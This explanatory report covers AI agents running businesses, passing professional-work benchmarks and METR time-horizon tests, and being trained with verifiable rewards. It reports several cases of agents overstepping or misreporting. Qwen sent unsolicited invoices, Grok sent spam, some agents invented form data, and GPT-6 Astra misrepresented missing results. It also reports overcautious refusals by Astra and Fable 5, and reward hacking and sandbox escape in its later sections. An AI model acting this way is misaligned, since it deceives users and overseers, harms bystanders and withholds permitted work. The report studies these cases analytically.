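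Some of the failure was due to the setup. The bank's service for issuing cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested the service properly. Login errors blocked advertising through Apple and Meta, and bot detectors kept the agent off several websites. Such barriers affect any agent that works online, however good its business sense. But the agent also didn't notice that its web browser was using up the Mac's memory, and it lost three hours to the resulting crash. It was better at the technical work. It made several sound changes to the app's code and kept finding ways round obstacles. It also persuaded the founder of a support group for irritable bowel syndrome to post about the app on the group's forum.

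Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the company's second trial, in which it gave seven models $300 and a Mac each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Together, the agents spent about $360 of their money, and running the models cost about another $2,800.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 tried to sell audits of public software projects. When its email services cut it off for sending too many messages, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices on a seller's behalf, to send 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to people who had never ordered an audit. Its logs contain the question of whether this was too aggressive, followed by the conclusion that it was a legitimate sales method. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them.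 One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

Most of the other agents did too little. Nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. The seven businesses attracted only 11 genuine visitors in total. Even a good shop might sell nothing to 11 people, so the trial is better evidence of how the agents looked for customers than of whether people wanted their products.

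### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The largest and most recent of these trials, which also used the strongest models, is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses and competed to make the most profit. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), every business started on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents had to think of a product, build a website and find customers, and they could create other agents to help.

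Andon Labs ruled out several easy or harmful approaches. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, which excluded the tactics Qwen and Grok had used. They also could not use human help or sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. They had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours.

All 15 businesses lost money. Their combined loss was $2,742, on 12 sales worth $825.91.

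| Model | Sales | Revenue | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

These figures leave out the cost of running the models for 77 hours, so the real losses were larger.

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and Andon Labs concluded that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra based that calculation more on pessimism than on data. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people ready to pay.

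Fable was the only model to sell steadily. Its best product lines were reports that builders need for energy-code permits, which brought in $316, and funeral programmes printed the same day, which brought in $338 from two orders. The funeral business also had the largest loss of the 15, at $503, so it must have spent about $840. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up and also promised customers things it did not yet have. Neon was also the most self-reliant of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a person.

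The order of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. Fable lost an average of $113 more than Astra, but results varied so much among each model's five businesses that the standard error of this difference (a measure of how far chance could shift it) is about $88. A second trial could easily reverse the first two places. The $167 gap between Astra and Neon has a standard error of about $54, so it is harder to attribute to luck.

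A business that spent nothing and sold nothing would have lost $0 and scored better than all 15. Few human start-ups make a profit in their first three days either, because they pay for a website and advertising before customers have heard of them. Without results from human founders working under the same rules, the losses don't show that the agents did worse than people would have.

The advertising results are more informative. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales at 4%. Bad luck would rarely reduce 26 sales to 11, so Fable's offers or websites were probably less convincing than usual. But a three-day-old website lacks the reviews and reputation of an established shop, which may explain part of the difference.

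Fable's five businesses spent about $1,710 in total. With 26 sales at the same average price, Fable would have earned about $1,640 and almost broken even, before the cost of running the model and filling the extra orders. Andon Labs concluded that the leading models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close, and at least Fable's results are consistent with that. In three days, without sending spam, it found 11 strangers willing to pay for something it had thought of itself, whereas the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial a few months earlier had found none.

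Agents have also done much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra, the immediate predecessor of the model that sold nothing, finished a simulated year with an average of about $15,500.

Fable seems better at planning a business than at running one. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking it for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick says he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in the plan at the end of a semester. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

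Mollick stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them poor value. He didn't know how well the model would handle the many parts of sales and marketing, and some of the infrastructure it needed did not exist yet. He thought he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. That is much more modest than a company without people, but it may be more useful, since most new businesses demand far more of their founders' time.

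### An app on Apple's App Store

An agent did much better when it had to release a product but not find buyers. Kapoor and colleagues run CRUX, a project that regularly carries out open-world evaluations. For the first one, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to sign the app with the right digital credentials, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through Apple's review.

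The agent succeeded, and the app went on sale in the store's usual way. The researchers had to step in once, when the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials, and they judged the intervention avoidable. The lapse resembled Luna's with its lateness policy, but this agent needed only one reminder to finish the job.

The whole trial cost about $1,000, including only $25 for developing the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check repeatedly whether Apple had finished its review, which a person would have done once or twice a day at no cost. The agent found a cheaper way of working during the trial, unprompted, and a simple program that woke it when the status changed would presumably have removed most of the remaining expense. A second app could therefore be far cheaper.

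The logs also showed that the agent invented a telephone number for Apple's review process, which a pass mark alone would not have revealed. Neon similarly made up dates of birth in MMM-Bench. In both cases, the agent entered false information in a form it had to complete to reach its goal.

This was one run with a simple app, so it does not give a success rate, and the agent might have failed with a harder app. It is still strong evidence that an agent can take a project through an unfamiliar company's procedures to a public release. The goal was easier than making a profit in one important way, because the app needed approval from Apple's reviewers but did not need to attract users. There was a similar split when GPT-5.6 Sol ran GutCheck, as it handled the code well and then spent most of its day looking for users.

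Cheap publication matters even if few of the products sell, because agents could submit spam apps in large numbers. Kapoor and colleagues advise app stores to prepare for this, and they told Apple about their result four weeks before making it public.

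## Professional work and the length of task agents can finish

In much paid work, a client describes a job, a professional does it, and the client accepts the result or sends it back. This is more like publishing the iPhone app than running a shop. Several research groups have turned such jobs into tests, using a professional's work as the standard.

### Three tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent gets the brief for each project and passes if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the paid freelancer's. In the first round, the best agent passed six projects, or 2.5%.

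That figure was soon out of date. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), still cited it as evidence of how badly agents do paid work. The next day, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Fable attempted all 240 projects, it passed 99 of them, and chance in the choice of test projects could shift its score by about six percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise.

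According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failures in the first round were work below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed files. A client can spot a missing file in seconds, but it may take an expert to see that an analysis is poor. Someone who hires an agent that passes four projects in ten therefore has to pay to check all ten, and the agent saves money only where checking costs much less than doing the work.

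Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more industries. More than 250 professionals in 55 industries supplied 1,490 assignments from their own work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The assignments include legal filings, financial models and designs for manufactured parts, and each would take a person a few hours to a few weeks. The finished product must be complete and correct to get any credit, so one missing document fails the whole assignment.

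In July 2026 the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's Codex scaffold, passed 26.2% of the assignments. The hardest tier consists of long jobs in which every step has to be right. Codex passed 8.6% of these, and the average for all systems was 2.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed none. More computing power didn't reliably help. One configuration used 763 million tokens, costing $630, and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

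Scores on this exam also depend on what a company allows its model to do. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5 for dangerous biology and hacking, and the evaluators reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks, many of them ordinary science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then took over, sometimes in the middle of a task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus stepped in. The combined score was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. It reflects what a customer gets, but the 22.8% is a better guide to Fable 5's ability.

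All of these models are several releases old. A single new model roughly doubled the best score on the Remote Labor Index, so the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably pass well over a quarter of the exam.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to how the exam's designers chose its fields. They argue that anyone tracking the best models should test them where they will matter most, not in proportion to each industry's share of the economy, and point out that many jobs can't justify the price of a top model. Their rival benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a reasonable way to follow the leading models, but a test of how agents do across working life in general should include industries like those too.

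Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested AI on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his job over to AI, but it failed every task he set. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch widened the trial in October to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong and her co-authors scored the results against the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. The best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

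Even a task that scored 65% counted as failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about those models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

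Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's overall ranking of AI capabilities.

Two features of the trial make this result look worse for AI than it is. First, Epoch removes tasks that the models have mastered. By October it had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test therefore covers only work at Epoch that AI can't yet do, and mastering one more task may not change a model's final score. Second, the standard is strict, since managers often send back a capable employee's first draft. However, Epoch's staff work on computers all day and know AI models unusually well, so many other workplaces would be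 harder for an agent.

| Test | Source of the tasks | Standard for a pass | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 paid freelance projects | Evaluators find the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 assignments from professionals | Complete and correct, with no partial credit | 26.2% of assignments (July 2026) |
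| Epoch's trial | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work | Every requirement for an employee's work | 65% of requirements, no task passed (October 2026) |

The scores in the last column measure different things. If a job has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how an agent can satisfy most of what an employer wants and still deliver almost nothing they can use unchanged. It also suggests that pass rates could rise quickly once agents meet nearly all the requirements of a typical job.

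### How METR measures a time horizon

A pass rate says little about how difficult the tasks were. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, therefore places tasks on a common scale: the time a skilled person needs to complete them. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

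1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, and get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task, *t*. (The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, so one very slow person has less influence than on an ordinary average.)
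3. An agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's probability of success, *P*, from the length of the task.

The curve has this form:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the difference in the inner brackets is zero and *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

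Take an agent with a horizon of 40 hours and a *b* of 0.6. An eight-hour task is a fifth as long as the horizon, and log₂ 5 is 2.32. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.39, exp(−1.39) is 0.25, and 1 / 1.25 is 0.80. The agent should therefore complete about 80% of eight-hour tasks. The same calculation gives these values for other lengths:

| Length of task for a person | log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* | Predicted success |
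|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.32 | 96% |
| 8 hours | 2.32 | 80% |
| 40 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 160 hours | −2.00 | 23% |

An 80% horizon comes from the same curve. For this agent it is about eight hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Descriptions of similar models can seem to conflict because they use different success rates. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), stated in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's 50% horizon for the best model of late 2025 was about five hours. With *b* at 0.6, a model with a five-hour horizon should succeed at 90% of 24-minute tasks, so both statements could be true of the same model.

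The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 40 hours might take an agent much less than a week. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so running it again would have helped only with the rest.

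A task also counts as long only if its steps depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex program, where each fix exposes a new bug that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The horizons METR has found

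METR published a major update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology publication The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon |
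|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. On METR's first set of tasks, released in March 2025, the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months, or roughly a threefold increase each year. The faster pace surprised even people close to the work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasts she made in January 2026, before she joined METR. Her middle estimate for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

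The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model passed nearly all of METR's tasks, so only a few hard ones could show where its limit was. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Long tasks are also hard to time. METR's enlarged January collection contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that the models still did worse than people where the work called for judgement. Longer tasks should make models less likely to pass nearly everything,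 but they also make it harder to time people. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that measurement is becoming more difficult.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because someone who gives up would have needed longer than those who finished.

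The doubling time is more robust because a constant error in the human times affects old and new models alike. But an error that grows with task length would distort it. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

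Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that every doubling in a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian estimated the relation between length and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming its shape. Difficulty was almost the same for tasks that take humans two minutes as for tasks that take them 30, but METR's assumption held up well outside that range. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons exaggerates how much the models had improved, but this criticism hardly applies to models that already handle tasks of several hours.

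### What a long horizon means in ordinary work

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. One reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

METR gives more specific reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The people who set the human times were also new to each task. An employee who knows the project might finish the same work much sooner, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work for a new hire or an outside contractor. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks,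 and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

Internal data from AI companies now give some idea of the difference. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a study of how its researchers use agents, two days before METR's update. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent with METR's 40-hour horizon and a *b* of 0.6 should finish more than 85% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

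In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such figures that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work. He compares 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimates that the best model on 1 September 2026 had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which implies METR-style horizons of between six and seven hours.

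Even the matched ratios do not compare equivalent figures, because Naam estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR measurements. The index combines results on many benchmarks into one score. His estimates are plausible, since a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours, but they could easily be off by a factor of two.

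The hours also aren't directly comparable, because METR counts how long a task would take a newcomer, while a company's own researchers probably have an insider in mind. If an insider works three times as fast, a six-hour METR task is a two-hour task at OpenAI, and the ratio of 33 falls to 11 without any change in what the agent can do.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam includes among those critics have raised. Researchers sometimes ask for an experiment that cannot work or a bug that does not exist, whereas METR can check that people are able to do most of its tasks. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon on feasible tasks, again with *b* at 0.6, but 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible. To reach 80% overall, it has to succeed at 94% of the rest, which cuts its 80% horizon from eight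 hours to about 1.6.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. If agents at OpenAI complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, they probably reach 50% at around two hours. METR's 40-hour horizon is about 20 times as long. Ratios of 20, 33 and 41 are all large, but they fall within the range METR expected between different kinds of work. Naam's figures therefore do not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, but they are a good reason not to tell an employer that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can take over a week of someone's work.

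OpenAI's public statements can be misread in a similar way. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and covers only well-defined tasks, so a system can meet it and still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers give it. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

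Results inside Anthropic might be better, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. But Anthropic has published much less than OpenAI about how well agents do its internal work. METR studied Anthropic's data in early November and found that the company's models were speeding up AI progress. Naam complains that Anthropic had the most compelling evidence removed from the published report.

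Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A widening gap would matter more than the gap's current size, since a constant ratio would only delay the arrival of long tasks in ordinary work. But at METR's pace, four months is barely more than one doubling, so a modest error in either the June or the October figure could hide that doubling. OpenAI also reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If they assign harder work whenever a better model arrives, the success rate on two-hour tasks can stay flat while the agents improve. OpenAI could separate the effect of harder tasks from that of better agents by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

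## Feedback: why checkable tasks improve fastest

One of the tasks in METR's November update that called for judgement was to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. One explanation for the models' weakness at such work is that developers have a training method that works very well when software can check the answer, but no equally good method for other tasks.

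### Training with automatic checks

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers can train it further with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published a widely copied version of this training in *DeepSeekMath*. It works as follows:

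1. The model receives a problem that a program can check, such as faulty code with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. The program checks each attempt and returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts become less probable.

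The comparison gives each attempt a number called its advantage, *A*:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / sd

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, the mean is the group's average reward, and sd is the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the second passes. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or 0.433.

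| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training raises the probability of every token in the second attempt, including those that had nothing to do with its success. Over thousands of problems, irrelevant tokens appear in both passing and failing attempts, so the adjustments to them roughly cancel out. The model can learn without being shown a solution, but it has to succeed occasionally. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will have at least one success in about 4% of groups of four and about 47% of groups of 64.

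The method can produce large gains. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a model trained on no worked solutions beyond those in its original training text. The model's average score on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The leading American companies publish much less about their training, so their methods may differ in important ways.

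### When results are late or need a human judge

Running a shop also has an automatic measure of success, since a program could read the shop's profit from its bank account. But profit arrives slowly and depends heavily on luck. Suppose a better pricing method adds $500 to a shop's monthly profit, but chance typically moves that profit by $2,000 either way. A developer would have to run 128 shops for a month with each pricing method for the difference to be twice its standard error. With enough processors, software can test 256 attempts at a programming problem in a minute.

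The month's profit is also a single number that sums up the results of thousands of decisions. A shop owner could add smaller rewards along the way, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, but it is hard to decide how many points a polite email to a supplier should earn.

For other work, such as advice on strategy, a person has to judge the result. A training run with 1,000 rounds, each using 64 problems and 16 attempts at each problem, produces about a million attempts. If an expert needed half an hour to judge each one, grading would take more than 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

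These obstacles make training harder but not impossible. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the standard methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. That seems right in principle, but a method that needs hundreds of shops to learn one lesson about pricing is of little practical use to a shopkeeper.

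### A compiler and a computer network

If quick feedback matters most, agents should do well even at large, complicated and unfamiliar tasks, as long as they can soon find out whether what they tried worked. Two results from 2026 fit this prediction.

The first is the compiler that Claude agents built for about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues note that it took weeks of agent time and substantial scaffolding. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) how the agents found their mistakes. They could run existing test programs and compare their work with GCC, a compiler programmers have relied on for decades. To find a fault, they compiled most of the Linux kernel's files with GCC and the rest with their own compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the files their own compiler had handled.

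The agents did less well on qualities that these tests didn't measure. Carlini reports that the compiler produced slower programs than GCC did with all its optimisations off, and that the compiler's own code was reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

The other result comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through one that represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without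 human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The network was much like an open-ended environment, because the agent had no list of permitted moves and had to find a weakness that the AI Security Institute had not planned. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had been through a security review. But an intruder usually learns quickly whether an attempt has given it more access, and can use that information at once.

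The test conditions also favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions. That is sensible when measuring ability, but the results don't show what an ordinary user could achieve. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no security team was watching. The lack of defenders matters most for the comparison with business, because on a real network a failed attempt may alert someone who then shuts the intruder out. Even so, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the result as a reason for organisations to reassess their resilience now.

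Agents could make mistakes on both projects with almost no consequences. The results are therefore good evidence that size, complexity and unfamiliarity don't by themselves stop agents from succeeding, but they don't show how much quick feedback helped and how much it helped that errors were harmless.

Agents also do badly at some tasks that are easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports internal OpenAI figures showing that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Kapoor and colleagues found that agents' time horizons were ten to a hundred times shorter when they operated a computer by looking at the screen than when they worked with text. Software can often check on-screen work automatically, for instance by confirming that a form contains the right entries.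 So although a quick check helps developers improve an agent, it doesn't ensure that the agent is already good at the task.

### Where developers have concentrated

Programming has also had far more attention than most other work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. Most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

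| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks neglect the work of managers, engineers and lawyers, and a lack of robots can't explain this because they work mostly on computers. Wang and colleagues say researchers favour fields where they can easily write instructions and verify results. Benchmarks are only a rough guide to companies' private training. Another limitation is that a language model sorted the tasks into fields, although it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time.

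This concentration makes it harder to tell why agents are so good at programming. Automatic checks may have made training more effective, or developers may have worked harder on programming because they understand it and can sell the result. The internet also holds a huge amount of code. If developers' effort explains much of the success, neglected fields could improve quickly once companies turn to them. Law may be an example. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey in March 2026, whereas GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

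### Reward hacking

Training strengthens whatever passes the check, whether or not it is what the developer wanted. Suppose the successful attempt in the earlier example had looked up the test's expected answers and printed them instead of fixing the code. Its advantage would still be 1.73, and the model would become more likely to do the same again. Training can thus teach reward hacking, as seen in the agent that paid testers to raise GutCheck's user count.

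*Reward Hacking* describes two cases from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to make a program for training language models run faster. It found a function that ran outside the timed part and moved the real work there, so the timer measured only a quick lookup. In the other, the model had to build a forecasting system, and it trained the system on the data the grader would use to score it.

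Cheating by AI agents has sometimes harmed people outside the test. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into working systems.

Repairing a faulty test won't be enough if training has given the model a general tendency to please whatever grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader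 wanted.

The experiment suggests that more of the training that makes models good at checkable tasks can also make them more likely to neglect what the check doesn't measure. An agent managing a shop, for example, might improve the sales figure its owner looks at while annoying the customers. But the experiment covered one run of a model from 2025, without safety training that might have reduced the effect, so it doesn't show how often current products behave this way.

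### Checklists and judges in place of automatic checks

Developers can also train models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward. This needs far fewer human judgements than grading every attempt, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they trained a language model to score well on a smaller reward model, its score on the large one rose at first and then fell, while its score on the smaller one kept rising.

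A rubric makes the judgement more specific by dividing it into a checklist of weighted items. The reward is the weight of the items an answer satisfies divided by the total weight. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for mentioning a dangerous drug interaction and 2 for plain language. An answer that satisfies the first and last items gets 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

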